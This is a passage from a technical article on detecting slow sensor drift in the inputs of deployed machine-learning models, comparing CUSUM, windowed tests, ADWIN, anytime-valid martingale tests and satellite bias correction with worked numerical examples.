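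*A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides that, for a given rate of false alarms, no chart has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM when the shift is twice the allowance. An allowance of 0.5 therefore suits a sudden shift of one standard error. The ramp passes that size on day 7 and keeps rising, so the proof does not apply to it directly.

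The advantage also appears in practice. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) compares an adaptive CUSUM with a Shewhart chart on escalator faults and repairs. By the 16th observation, the CUSUM had passed 5.5, which triggers an alarm even at a setting that gives one false alarm in about 3,000 observations. The Shewhart chart raised no alarm even at a setting that gives one false alarm in 50 observations.

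The Page–Hinkley test is a close relative of CUSUM that replaces the reference mean with the running mean of all readings so far, x̄ₜ:

mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − x̄ₜ − k)

It raises an alarm when mₜ has risen more than h above its lowest value so far. With a fixed mean in place of x̄ₜ, it gives the same alarms as CUSUM. The running mean is convenient when engineers have no reference, but it absorbs part of a slow drift. If monitoring starts on the day the ramp starts, it absorbs half the drift, because the running mean rises half as fast as the readings.

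### How soon each method reaches its limit

The table gives the approximate day each method would reach its limit if the readings followed their average path with no random variation. The tests on means use a limit of three standard errors. CUSUM and Page–Hinkley use daily means, with an allowance of 0.5 standard errors and a limit of 5 standard errors.

| Method | Mean rises 0.01σ a day | Mean rises 0.001σ a day |
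|---|---|---|
| Mean of one day | Day 21 | Day 212 |
| Mean of the last 7 days | Day 11 | Day 83 |
| Mean of the last 30 days | Day 15 | Day 53 |
| CUSUM | Day 12 | Day 62 |
| Page–Hinkley, started with the drift | Day 20 | Day 109 |

On day 12 the daily mean is only 1.7 standard errors above the reference on average, but every day since day 4 has added to the CUSUM. A seven-day mean does about as well because it also combines evidence from several days. But the best window depends on the speed of the drift, which engineers rarely know beforehand. A week suits the faster ramp and a month suits the slower one, while the same CUSUM settings do reasonably well on both.

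These figures exaggerate the advantage of CUSUM over the daily test, because a chance high reading can trigger the daily test well before day 21. When random variation is included, the first alarm comes on about day 14 on average for the daily test and day 11 for CUSUM, so the gain is about three days instead of nine. CUSUM also gives slightly fewer false alarms, about one in 930 days against one in 740 for the daily test, if both test only for a rise.

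CUSUM accumulates errors in the reference as well as drift. If the reference contained only 200 readings, its mean could easily be off by one standard error. CUSUM would accumulate this error as if it were a lasting shift and raise a false alarm after about ten days on average. Methods that accumulate evidence therefore need a large reference.

When a detector tests a new window after every reading, neighbouring windows share most of their data. Ordinary tests then have an unknown false-alarm rate, according to *Background*, the documentation of Alibi Detect, an open-source library of drift detectors. The library's online detectors instead let engineers choose the expected run time, which is the average number of readings before a false alarm. A longer run time means fewer false alarms but slower detection.

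The documentation recommends a reference about ten times as large as the expected run time. At 200 readings a day, one false alarm a year corresponds to an expected run time of 73,000 readings. The reference should therefore contain about 730,000 readings, which would take ten years to collect from one sensor. Using daily averages reduces this burden only if engineers can assume how those averages vary.

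### Counting the model's mistakes

When true outcomes are available, engineers can monitor the model's errors directly. The drift detection method (DDM) is a standard example. After t labelled cases, it calculates the error rate so far, pₜ, and its standard error, sₜ = √(pₜ(1 − pₜ)/t). It stores as p_min and s_min the values from the point where their sum was lowest. It gives a warning when pₜ + sₜ reaches p_min + 2s_min and raises an alarm at p_min + 3s_min.

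The risk model from the earlier worked example is wrong in 22.2 per cent of cases when the sensor is accurate and 26.7 per cent when it reads half a standard deviation high. If that offset appeared suddenly after 10,000 labelled cases, DDM would need about 2,400 more to raise an alarm, which would take 12 days at 200 cases a day. The delay is this long partly because the error rate DDM tracks still includes the earlier cases.

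A slow drift is much harder to detect this way. A small offset changes the model's answer only for cases near the decision boundary, where both answers are almost equally likely to be right. The error rate therefore rises roughly with the square of the offset. On day 11 of the ramp, when CUSUM typically raises its alarm, the error rate has risen by about a quarter of a percentage point. A three-standard-error test on each day's 200 outcomes would reach its limit on about day 74, compared with day 21 for the same test on the readings.

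Engineers can learn more from the same outcomes by checking probability calibration. The gap between the mean predicted risk and the observed rate grows almost in proportion to the offset. In a daily test, that gap reaches three standard errors on about day 27. Unlike a test on the inputs, this test also measures an error in the model's output.

Late outcomes delay both methods by the full time they take to arrive. If that is 30 days, engineers learn of the day-27 calibration error on day 57 and the day-74 rise in mistakes on day 104. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) add that labelling can be expensive or even impossible, and that labels collected only to check a stable model are wasted.

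### Many inputs at once

A model with many inputs gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. When each feature is tested separately, the usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of features. Suppose a model has 128 independent features, as the gas dataset does, and only one of them follows the ramp. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 0.27 per cent a day, the limit for each feature must rise from 3 to about 4.25 standard errors. The drifting feature then reaches the limit on day 30 instead of day 21.

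A single test on all the features can be slower. If engineers add up the squared deviations of all 128 features when only one is drifting, the noise in the other 127 hides the drift, and the total does not reach its limit until about day 50. But if all 128 features drift together at the same speed, the total reaches its limit on about day 4.

Testing each feature separately has two further weaknesses, according to Alibi Detect. The Bonferroni correction is too cautious when features are correlated, which makes real drift harder to detect. The tests can also miss a change in how features relate to one another if each feature's own distribution stays the same.

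Dimension reduction compresses the inputs before testing and is meant to remove noise. Its effect on power depends on how much of the drift it keeps. Suppose engineers reduce the 128 features to 32 directions and sum the squared deviations along them. If those directions contain all of the drift, the test reaches its limit on day 37 instead of day 50. If the engineers choose the directions at random, typically only half the drift's length survives, and the test takes until about day 73. If the reduction removes all of the drift, the test cannot detect it.

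Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these choices in *Failing Loudly*, an influential study using two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects. They tested raw pixels, principal components, random projections, autoencoders and the outputs of an image classifier. They applied KS tests with a Bonferroni correction or MMD to these representations, and also tried a domain classifier. They simulated changes such as added noise, adversarial alterations and the removal of images from one class. They varied the strength of the change, the share of images affected and the number of new images, from 10 to 10,000.

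Tests on the outputs of a classifier already trained to label the images performed best overall. The theory behind this approach assumes that only the proportions of the classes change, but the approach also worked well for other changes. Domain classifiers helped show which images had changed and whether the change was harmful.

The experiments compared unchanged images with images that had already shifted, so they do not show how early each method would detect a slow drift. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that any compression can hide a change completely. They suggest this is very unlikely unless an adversary designs the change, but they did not test this.

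A detector that monitors only a model's output can miss sensor drift. The linear model with sensitivities (2, −2), for example, gives the same output when both sensors drift up by the same amount, so the detector would not raise an alarm. This is acceptable if engineers care only about this model's predictions, but not if they want to maintain the sensors or if another model uses the same readings.

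### Recent tests

A larger sample usually makes a change easier to detect. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested this on aerial photographs. They trained three image classifiers on one collection and then gave them photographs from two others, using only the classes the collections shared. The smallest classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2 per cent to 84.4 per cent on one of the new collections. The detectors took windows of 16, 32 or 64 images and compared the classifier's internal features with the reference.

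With the smallest classifier and that collection, detection generally improved as the window grew. A Cramér–von Mises test did consistently well even with a window of 16 images, but a detector based on Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between distributions, rarely raised an alarm when the window was small. Results also varied between classifiers and collections.

Detectors that scored each photograph separately needed no window but were much less reliable. Their AUC was between 0.71 and 0.77, and a threshold that caught 95 per cent of the shifted images also flagged at least 83 per cent of the ordinary ones.

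The change in this study was sudden and complete, so every image in a window had shifted. In a slow drift, a larger window also includes older readings that have drifted less, which is why the 30-day mean detected the faster ramp later than the 7-day mean did. Almansour and Tonguz measured how long the detectors took to compute their results but left out the time needed to fill a window. For a sensor that ages over months, that wait matters far more than milliseconds of computation.

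Tan and colleagues tested much smaller changes. They simulated 100 independent features and shifted each feature's mean by 0.01 to 0.04 standard deviations. The smallest shift equals one day's rise in the ramp example. In the main comparison, each method used roughly the same amount of computation, so fast methods could use far more data. In a separate experiment, each method received 5,000 new samples. The table shows how often some of the methods missed the shift in 100 simulations.

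| Method | New samples | Shift of 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS with Bonferroni | 87,900 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MMD, averaged over batches | 10,000 | 96% | 85% | 25% | 1% |
| MMD with reshuffling | 100 | 94% | 93% | 96% | 84% |
| KS with Bonferroni | 5,000 | 91% | 48% | 13% | 0% |
| MMD, averaged over batches | 5,000 | 92% | 88% | 52% | 17% |

KS got a perfect score largely because it was fast enough to use nearly nine times as many samples as batched MMD. With 5,000 samples, KS missed the smallest shift almost as often as MMD, though it was clearly better at detecting the larger ones. At 200 readings a day, 5,000 samples would take 25 days to collect.

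No method was best for every change. When only the correlations between features changed, KS missed the change at least 91 per cent of the time, even with 87,900 samples, because it tests each feature separately. A batched method based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the joint distributions, missed the weakest of these changes 5 per cent of the time and never missed the others. All the shifts were abrupt, so these results measure sensitivity to small differences but not the delay in detecting a gradual shift.

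Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) include a gradual change in their benchmark, *OOD-RL-Bench*, though it is in the physical system rather than in a sensor. They tested eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft that a trained controller was trying to land, after fitting the detectors to 30 normal flights. In 20 test flights, the spacecraft's movements became steadily more exaggerated from step 166, and the change took 200 steps to reach its full size.

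A detector that separates drifted data from normal data well can still raise an alarm late. The detector that best separated drifting flights from normal ones, with an AUC of 0.869, predicted each new state from the previous state and the controller's action. It took 326 steps on average to raise an alarm, out of a possible 334. Its alarm threshold was the highest score it had produced on normal calibration data, and the scores of drifting flights seldom exceeded it. The fastest detector used statistics such as the averages and slopes of recent readings. It had a lower AUC, 0.799, but raised an alarm after 81 steps on average, when the drift was about 40 per cent complete.

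CUSUM was not the best detector of gradual drift in that test, although Mittag and colleagues had expected it to suit this kind of fault. Its AUC averaged over all nine kinds of fault in the benchmark was 0.495, no better than chance. This is likely because a spacecraft's position and speed change throughout a normal landing, so a CUSUM with a fixed reference mean accumulates ordinary movement along with the fault. Even on undisturbed flights, CUSUM scores tended to be higher late in the flight than early on.

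CUSUM requires readings with a constant mean before the drift begins, as in the ramp example. For a moving system, engineers can apply CUSUM to the innovations instead, but if the state estimate follows the drifting sensor, the innovations contain little drift for CUSUM to add up.

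## Should inputs be compared with a fixed or a rolling reference?

A reference made of recent inputs has the same weakness as a state estimate that follows its sensor. Both move with the drift, so new readings never look far from them. In the ramp example, the readings move by 3.65σ in a year. But the previous seven days are on average four days old, so each day's mean is expected to exceed theirs by only 0.04σ. The standard error of that difference is 0.076σ, so the drift contributes only about half a standard error, however long it continues.

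With a rolling reference and limits of three standard errors, the drift only raises the daily chance of an alarm from 1 in 370 to 1 in 145. An engineer would see two or three alarms a year instead of one, and would probably dismiss each as chance. With a fixed reference, the same test usually raises an alarm within about two weeks.

The table shows the expected difference between one day's mean and several possible references.

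| Reference | Day 30 | Day 365 | Day 730 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from before the drift | 0.30σ | 3.65σ | 7.30σ |
| All readings since the drift began | 0.15σ | 1.83σ | 3.65σ |
| Same date a year earlier | 0.30σ | 3.65σ | 3.65σ |
| Seven days, after a gap of 30 days | 0.30σ | 0.34σ | 0.34σ |
| Previous seven days | 0.04σ | 0.04σ | 0.04σ |

The difference between current inputs and a fixed reference equals the total drift. A rolling reference moves with the inputs, so the difference levels off at the speed of the drift times the average age of the reference, which can be too small to detect when drift is slow. Even so, most drift detectors use sliding windows, according to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), a survey of detectors that work without labels.

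Longer windows make a rolling comparison more sensitive to slow drift. If engineers compare the last ten days with the ten days before, the ramp produces a difference of 0.1σ, or 3.2 standard errors. A drift a tenth as fast needs windows of about 45 days. But for any window length, a slow enough drift never produces a difference that reaches the limit. For two 30-day windows, this happens below 0.0018σ a day, or 0.67σ a year. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* describes the opposite risk, that large windows may miss rapid changes.

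A gap between the two windows also makes the reference older. Researchers have tried this on event logs to detect changes in business processes. *Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020) reports that an earlier method with such a gap could not detect 8 of 18 kinds of gradual change and tended to report two drifts for each real one, one at the start and one at the end. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) adds that the length of the gap is hard to choose and that a poor choice can cause some drifts to be missed.

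These studies are weak tests of the choice between references, because none ran the same detector with both a fixed and a rolling reference on a slow drift. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of e-commerce data, used a rolling reference on one dataset and a fixed one on another. It reports that the fixed reference substantially reduced computation, but the two datasets differ too much to show which reference detects drift better. The case for a fixed reference rests mainly on the arithmetic above.

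### Seasons and legitimate change

The arithmetic assumes that the inputs would stay the same without drift, which is often untrue. Suppose the measured quantity swings by σ either side of its yearly average, and engineers collect the reference in midwinter. Readings from a sensor with no drift would cross the three-standard-error limit after about 39 days and stay beyond it for more than nine months. Pooling a whole year into one reference would not solve this, since midsummer readings would still lie σ above the yearly average.

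Engineers can instead compare each week with the same calendar week of another year. This removes the regular seasonal pattern, but the weather still varies from year to year. If the weekly averages vary between years with a standard deviation of 0.3σ, the difference between two years has a standard deviation of 0.42σ, and the three-standard-error limit rises to 1.27σ. The ramp would take about 127 days to reach it. More readings per day would hardly help, because the weather causes nearly all of this noise.

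Comparing readings with those from the year before is still a rolling comparison, with a one-year lag. A drift of 0.001σ a day produces a yearly difference of 0.37σ, which never reaches the limit. If engineers keep the first trusted year as a permanent reference and compare each week with the same week of that year, the same drift reaches the limit after about three and a half years. Season matching therefore works well with a fixed reference, but the combination requires a full year of readings from a sensor known to be sound.

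*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) takes a more general approach and tests the inputs conditional on a known context, such as time, lighting or weather. The new data can cover only part of the range of contexts in the reference. For example, if a camera's new images all happen to be taken at night, they need not cause an alarm as long as they resemble the night images in the reference. A simple version for a single sensor is to use the reference data to fit a model that predicts the reading from the outdoor temperature, then monitor the difference between the actual and predicted readings.

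Conditioning on a context removes every change that the context can predict. The calendar week is a fairly safe context, but the number of days since installation is not, because it predicts the sensor's ageing perfectly. A context calculated from the drifting sensor has the same fault. Splitting the reference by context also leaves fewer readings for each comparison.

Neither method handles long-term trends. If a hospital's patients get older every year, a fixed reference will keep causing alarms long after everyone knows the reason. Engineers could subtract the expected trend, but that would also remove any sensor drift with the same rate and direction.

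One practical option is to compare inputs with both a fixed and a rolling reference. A sudden offset of 0.3σ exceeds the limit against both on the first day. Within a week it disappears from the rolling comparison, but the difference from the fixed reference remains. The ramp eventually exceeds the limit against the fixed reference, but not against the rolling one. If a legitimate change has put the fixed comparison into permanent alarm, the rolling comparison can still detect the fault if someone drops a sensor the following month. Running two tests adds false alarms, but raising both limits from 3 to 3.2 standard errors compensates for them.

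### ADWIN's adaptive window

ADWIN (adaptive windowing), introduced by Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà in 2007, is a compromise between a fixed and a rolling reference. It keeps a window of past readings that grows as long as the average appears constant. After each new reading, it checks every way of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold for any split, it discards the older part and raises an alarm.

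*Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) uses this threshold, for readings scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

ε_cut = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n₀)) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n₁))

A smaller δ makes false alarms rarer and the threshold larger.

Bifet and Gavaldà's *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams* gives two guarantees for a slightly different threshold. If the true average has been constant throughout the window, the probability of a cut at any given step is at most δ. If the true averages of an older and a newer part differ by more than twice the threshold, ADWIN cuts the window with probability at least 1 − δ. According to the 2021 analysis, the original proof is incomplete because it treats the window's length as fixed in advance, when the length depends on the data. The analysis gives new bounds for abrupt and gradual changes, but these limit the total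 error of ADWIN's running average, not the delay before an alarm.

The difference matters when drift is slow. Suppose the sensor in the ramp example has a range of 10σ, so σ is 0.1 on the scaled readings, and δ is set for a year of data by the rule in the 2021 paper. If the drift is already under way when the window starts, the means of the window's two halves differ by half the drift across the window. That difference reaches the threshold when the window is about 139 days long. ADWIN then discards the older half, and the window grows back to the same length in another 70 days.

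ADWIN detects this ramp, with an alarm about every 70 days, and its running average never falls more than about 0.7σ behind. But each cut discards the oldest readings, which are the best evidence of what the sensor used to report. After two years the sensor has drifted by 7.3σ, and ADWIN's window contains only readings from the last few months. This suits a system that needs an up-to-date average, but not a frozen model that relies on the original relation between reading and quantity, unless engineers store the original readings elsewhere and add up the changes between alarms.

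### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

CUSUM and the other detectors in the previous section limit only how often false alarms occur on average. A test martingale gives a stronger guarantee by keeping the probability of ever giving a false alarm below a chosen level, however often engineers look at the results.

It works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. For each reading, let p be the share of reference readings at or below it. If nothing has changed and the reference is perfect, p is on average ½. A bet on upward drift multiplies the wealth by

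1 + η(p − ½)

where η is the size of the bet, which the bettor must choose before seeing the reading. With η = 0.5, a reading at the 90th percentile multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and one at the 10th percentile by 0.8. Without drift these factors average 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5 per cent. An alarm at that point is valid however long the test has been running.

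Early versions for machine learning ranked each reading among all those seen so far. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, describe the resulting contamination: after a change, new readings enter the comparison sample and make later ones look typical. A method that Shaer and colleagues published the same year uses a fixed reference instead. Because a finite reference is never perfect, the method charges a penalty on every bet, in proportion to an error margin

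ε = √(ln(2/α′)/(2n))

where n is the number of reference readings and α′ is the accepted probability that the reference is further off than this. For 1,000 readings and α′ = 0.05, ε is 0.043. A constant bet gains on average only if the mean of p differs from ½ by more than this margin. If both the test and the reference have a 5 per cent chance of failing, the overall probability of a false alarm is at most 9.75 per cent.

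This guarantee slows detection. Before a change, each bet loses wealth on average because of the penalty, and the bettor has to win it back afterwards. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulations, the readings suddenly rose by one standard deviation. Shaer and colleagues' method took a median of 24 readings to detect the rise when it came at the start, but 216 when it came after 4,000 normal readings.

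Liu and colleagues shorten this delay by dividing the initial wealth among many bettors, one for each possible starting time. Each bettor keeps its share until its starting time, so the one that starts just after the change has lost nothing. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the waiting time. In the same simulation, the new method detected 90 per cent of the changes within 72 readings, compared with 245 for the older one. They also prove that no test with this kind of guarantee can avoid logarithmic growth, even if both distributions are known in advance.

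Their formula allows a rough comparison with CUSUM. If the ramp starts after a year without drift and the reference error is negligible, the wealth should reach 20 by about day 22, while CUSUM reaches its limit on about day 12. With 10,000 reference readings, the penalty delays the alarm to about day 26. Engineers then wait roughly two weeks longer than with CUSUM, but they have at most a small chance of a false alarm over the sensor's whole life, while CUSUM at its earlier settings gives one about every two and a half years. Whether the longer wait is worthwhile depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes.

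These figures come from applying a general bound to the ramp, because the theory on delays assumes a sudden change to a new, constant distribution. Liu and colleagues simulated gradual drift, but the mean rose by 0.015 to 0.05 standard deviations per reading, 300 to 1,000 times as fast as the ramp.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the penalty altogether. The n reference readings divide the scale into n + 1 intervals. If nothing has changed, the probability that new reading number t falls in a given interval is

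(1 + earlier new readings in that interval)/(n + t)

An interval that already contains many readings is probably wide, so more will probably fall in it. The bettor bets against these exact probabilities and needs no separate allowance for reference error.

The method detected distortion sooner than two alternatives when the reference was small. Kuang and Xia monitored the uncertainty of an image classifier's predictions on heavily distorted images. With 20 reference images, their test reached 80 per cent detection after 28 distorted images. A test with a growing reference needed 176, and Shaer and colleagues' fixed-reference method had not reached 80 per cent after 5,000. With 50 reference images, Kuang and Xia's test needed 20 distorted images, the growing reference 40 and Shaer and colleagues' method 94. A fixed reference can therefore perform worse than a growing one if the allowance for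 its error is too cautious.

However, avoiding the penalty means that an offset present from the start becomes harder to detect the longer it goes unnoticed. With n reference readings, the average payoff of each bet has shrunk in proportion to (n + 1)/(n + t) by the t-th new reading, because the test increasingly treats the odd pattern as error in the reference. With 1,000 reference readings, only a tenth of the initial payoff remains by the 9,000th new reading.

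Like the Mann–Whitney test, bets on whether readings are high or low can miss a change in spread. Kuang and Xia multiplied the spread of readings centred on zero by 1.5. Tests based on high and low ranks had almost no power after 1,000 readings, while a test that compared the tails with the centre almost always detected the change. A test that split its wealth equally between the two kinds of bet did nearly as well.

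The same approach can monitor a model's errors when labels are available. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) calculate an upper limit on the original error rate from a fixed, labelled sample. They also calculate a lower limit on the new error rate, valid at every point during monitoring, and raise an alarm when it exceeds that upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance. The false-alarm guarantee holds even while the new data keep drifting, but the test then uses the average error since monitoring began, so good early results dilute the effect of a slow decline.

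### How large an offset can stay hidden

Someone could also try to mislead a model by biasing its inputs slowly, hoping the monitoring would adapt to the bias. The choice between a fixed and a rolling reference determines whether the resulting error has a limit.

A fixed reference limits how large an undetected offset can become. With 1,000 reference readings, the mean of p has an error margin of 0.043, the same amount that an offset of 0.15σ would move it. If the reference's own error conceals part of the offset, Liu and colleagues' test could miss an offset of up to about 0.31σ. Any larger constant offset will eventually cause an alarm, provided the reference's error is within its margin. With 10,000 readings, the limit falls to about 0.10σ. A self-updating reference limits only the speed of the change, so given enough time the total offset can become as large as the sensor's range allows.

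A better test can lower the limit but not remove it. Kuang and Xia prove a ceiling for every test that promises to keep false alarms below α for all possible distributions. For normally distributed readings and an offset of μ standard deviations, the probability of ever detecting it is at most

Φ(√n μ − Φ⁻¹(1 − α))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 reference readings, the ceiling is 94 per cent for an offset of 0.1σ, 47 per cent for 0.05σ and 16 per cent for 0.02σ. Waiting longer doesn't help, because new readings reveal more and more about the present distribution but nothing further about the original one.

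### Building and replacing a reference

The reference should represent the sensor as it was during training. Engineers should take it from the training period, or compare data from after deployment with that period before using them as the reference. If the sensor drifted between training and deployment, a reference taken from the first weeks after deployment will include that offset, and no later comparison with it will reveal the offset. The sensor should also have been calibrated recently, and the reference period should cover the ordinary range of conditions, which usually means at least a year where seasons matter.

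Readings from the same day are rarely independent, so the number of readings can overstate how precisely their average is known. A week of the ramp example contains 1,400 readings. If they were independent, the standard error of their average would be 0.027σ. If real conditions also shift each day's average by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2σ, the standard error is 0.080σ, about three times as large, and collecting more readings in the same week would barely reduce it. The formulas for n above assume independent readings, so under these conditions engineers should count days rather than readings.

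A rule that adds only normal-looking data to the reference is not enough to keep drift out. Suppose a system adds each day's readings to a rolling seven-day reference if they lie within three standard errors of it. In the ramp example, nearly every day's readings pass, and the reference drifts along with the sensor. It is safer to store the reference where the monitoring software can read but not change it, and to add new data only after a check that doesn't depend on the sensor's own readings.

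Legitimate change will still make it necessary to replace the reference occasionally. A named person, preferably not the one responsible for silencing alarms, should approve each new reference and record the reason. Comparing each candidate only with its immediate predecessor would turn a series of fixed references into a slow rolling one. If each comparison can miss an offset of 0.10σ, five replacements can let through a total offset of 0.5σ. The team should therefore keep the original reference permanently, compare every candidate with it, and accept only the part of the difference that independent evidence explains.

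## Can a system tell a drifting sensor from a changing world?

Suppose a weather station's temperature readings all rise by 1 °C. The air may have warmed by 1 °C, or the instrument may have begun to read 1 °C high. Both would produce the same readings, and therefore the same statistics, so no detector or neural network that receives only those readings can distinguish between the two.

Any mixture of sensor drift and real warming fits the readings equally well. More readings measure the total rise more precisely but don't show how much of it comes from each. Gain errors cause the same problem. Readings that swing 10 per cent more widely around zero could come from a gain of 1.1 or from a wider swing in the actual temperature.

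An engineer can still make an informed guess, but the information has to come from somewhere else. Suppose that the station's annual mean temperature normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and that the offsets of similar thermometers change over a year with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. If both changes are independent and normally distributed, the best estimate of the sensor's share of the rise is

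0.1²/(0.1² + 0.5²) ≈ 4 per cent

That is 0.04 °C, with a standard error of about 0.1 °C. A million more readings would leave both figures unchanged. For a cheap thermometer whose offset varies as much as the climate does, the best estimate would attribute half the rise to the sensor and half to the climate, with a standard error of 0.35 °C. Methods that correct a sensor by making its new readings match the old distribution assume that the whole rise came from the sensor.

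### Evidence from outside the readings

The most direct test is to measure a known standard. If a technician puts the thermometer in melting ice, the true temperature is 0 °C whatever the weather, so a reading of 1 °C means an offset of 1 °C. Finding the gain requires a second standard. If the same thermometer reads 41.8 °C in a bath held at 40 °C, its reading has risen 40.8 °C for a true rise of 40 °C, which is a gain of 1.02.

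A trusted instrument beside the sensor can do the same job during normal operation. Both measure the same air, so subtracting one reading from the other removes the true temperature, including its changes with the weather, and leaves the difference between the two offsets plus some noise. This makes a small drift much easier to see.

The trusted instrument has to stay in place, or at least be brought back regularly. *Statistical Study of Sensor Data and Investigation of ML-based Calibration Algorithms* (2025) compared low-cost carbon dioxide sensors with reference measurements at Cape Point in South Africa. Models fitted to earlier data had larger errors when they corrected readings from March to October 2023, although the corrected readings were still much better than the uncorrected ones.

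Redundant sensors help when no single one is trusted. If one of three thermometers disagrees with the other two, it is probably at fault, whereas a disagreement between only two doesn't show which is wrong. If each of the three has a 5 per cent chance of drifting by a degree in a year, and the faults are independent, one drifted thermometer is at least 19 times as likely as two that have drifted together. But thermometers from the same batch, ageing in the same sun, may well drift together, and if two of the three do, the accurate one will look faulty.

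Comparing models can expose a similar disagreement. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, the two temperature models each passed standard tests of generalisation, calibration and robustness. Their disagreement, which varied with the true temperature, appeared only when the models were compared.

Physical constraints are the last kind of evidence. Relative humidity near the ground rarely exceeds 100 per cent, so a sensor that shows 105 per cent in fog is almost certainly reading high. *Data Quality Audit and Bivariate Temperature-Humidity Analysis of a Long-Term LoRaWAN Network* (2026) describes a less strict constraint. A model predicts humidity from temperature and the time of day or year, and an error more than three times its usual size counts as a possible sign of slow drift, even if the reading is plausible. Such an error could come from drift in the humidity sensor or the thermometer,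 or from an unusually dry season, and the error alone doesn't identify the cause.

### Variational bias correction

Weather forecasters have to solve this problem every day for a large number of satellite instruments. In *Observational bias correction in data assimilation*, a lecture on practice at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), Bormann, Hersbach and Dee (2023) point out that "there is no true reference in the real world" and that forecasters have only differences to work with.

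ECMWF estimates the state of the atmosphere by data assimilation, which starts from a short forecast, called the background, and adjusts it towards the latest observations, much as the Kalman filter described earlier does. The adjusted state is called the analysis. Satellites measure radiation rather than air temperature itself, and forecasters express this radiation as a brightness temperature. An observation operator, written h, calculates the brightness temperature that a satellite should report for a given state of the atmosphere.

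A lasting gap between the measured and calculated values can come from the instrument, the observation operator or the forecast model. Comparisons sometimes show which one is responsible. Bormann and colleagues describe one channel on the NOAA-14 satellite that read 2.0 K above the calculated values. The same channel on NOAA-16 showed no such gap, so the fault lay in the NOAA-14 instrument. On Meteosat-9, ice built up on a sensor and changed the wavelengths it responded to, which made the gap drift.

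Investigating every channel by hand is practically impossible, since one instrument, IASI, has 8,461 of them. In 2006 ECMWF therefore introduced variational bias correction (VarBC), which estimates the atmosphere and the satellite biases together. It looks for the state x and the bias parameters β that minimise

J(x, β) = (x − x_b)ᵀB_x⁻¹(x − x_b) + (β − β_b)ᵀB_β⁻¹(β − β_b) + (y − h(x) − c(x, β))ᵀR⁻¹(y − h(x) − c(x, β))

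The first term penalizes estimates of the atmosphere that differ from the background forecast x_b. The matrix B_x describes the forecast's expected errors, so the same difference gets a larger penalty where the forecast is usually accurate.

The second term penalizes changes in the bias parameters from β_b, their values in the previous cycle. A small B_β makes the correction change slowly.

The third term penalizes any gap that remains between the observations y and the calculated values h(x) after the correction c(x, β). The matrix R describes the expected errors of the observations, so the term penalizes a gap less if the instrument is noisy.

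The correction usually has the form

c = β₀ + β₁p₁ + … + βₙpₙ

where β₀ is a constant offset and the predictors p include the thickness of atmospheric layers, which depends on their temperature. A separate part corrects for the angle at which the satellite looks down. Bormann and colleagues advise against using too many predictors, because a very flexible correction can remove real weather as well as bias.

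Estimating both together does not separate sensor drift from real change using one satellite's data alone. If h(x) rises by 1 K and the correction falls by 1 K, the third term stays the same for that satellite. How the gap is divided then depends on the first two terms, which contain only prior expectations, like the two standard deviations in the thermometer example. To separate drift from real change using data, the system needs an anchor observation, which measures the atmosphere and has c = 0.

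### A scalar example

Fowler, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of the timing of anchor observations*, reduce the problem to a single temperature x, one satellite that reads x + β, and one anchor that reads x. The background has an error variance of B_x = 1, the satellite R_sat = 1 and the previous bias estimate B_β = 0.5. The gain K_β is the share of the satellite's innovation that goes into the bias estimate. Their formula can be rearranged as

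K_β = B_β/(B_β + R_sat + P), with P = B_xR_a/(B_x + R_a)

where R_a is the anchor's error variance. P is the variance of the temperature estimate after the system has combined the background with the anchor.

Without an anchor, P is 1 and the gain is 0.5/2.5 = 0.20. An anchor with a variance of 1 lowers P to 0.5 and raises the gain to 0.25. A perfect anchor lowers P to zero and raises the gain to 0.33. The more accurate the temperature estimate, the larger the share of the remaining gap the system can attribute to the satellite.

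If the satellite reads 1 K above the forecast and there is no anchor, the system raises its estimate of the satellite's bias by 0.20 K, raises its temperature estimate by 0.40 K, and treats the remaining 0.40 K as noise. It makes the same adjustments whether the satellite reads too high or the forecast is too cold.

### How a model's error becomes a sensor correction

Suppose the example continues for many cycles, and each new forecast moves a tenth of the way from the latest analysis towards the model's climate, which is the temperature at which the model would settle without observations. The satellite could start out reading 1 K above the forecast either because it reads 1 K high and the model's climate is right, or because it is accurate and the model's climate is 1 K too cold.

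The table shows how much the system subtracts from the satellite's readings on average, assuming that the variances stay the same in every cycle.

| Anchor | Gain | Satellite 1 K high, first cycle | Satellite 1 K high, eventually | Model 1 K cold, first cycle | Model 1 K cold, eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 K | 1.00 K | 0.20 K | 1.00 K |
| Variance of 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 K | 1.00 K | 0.13 K | 0.09 K |
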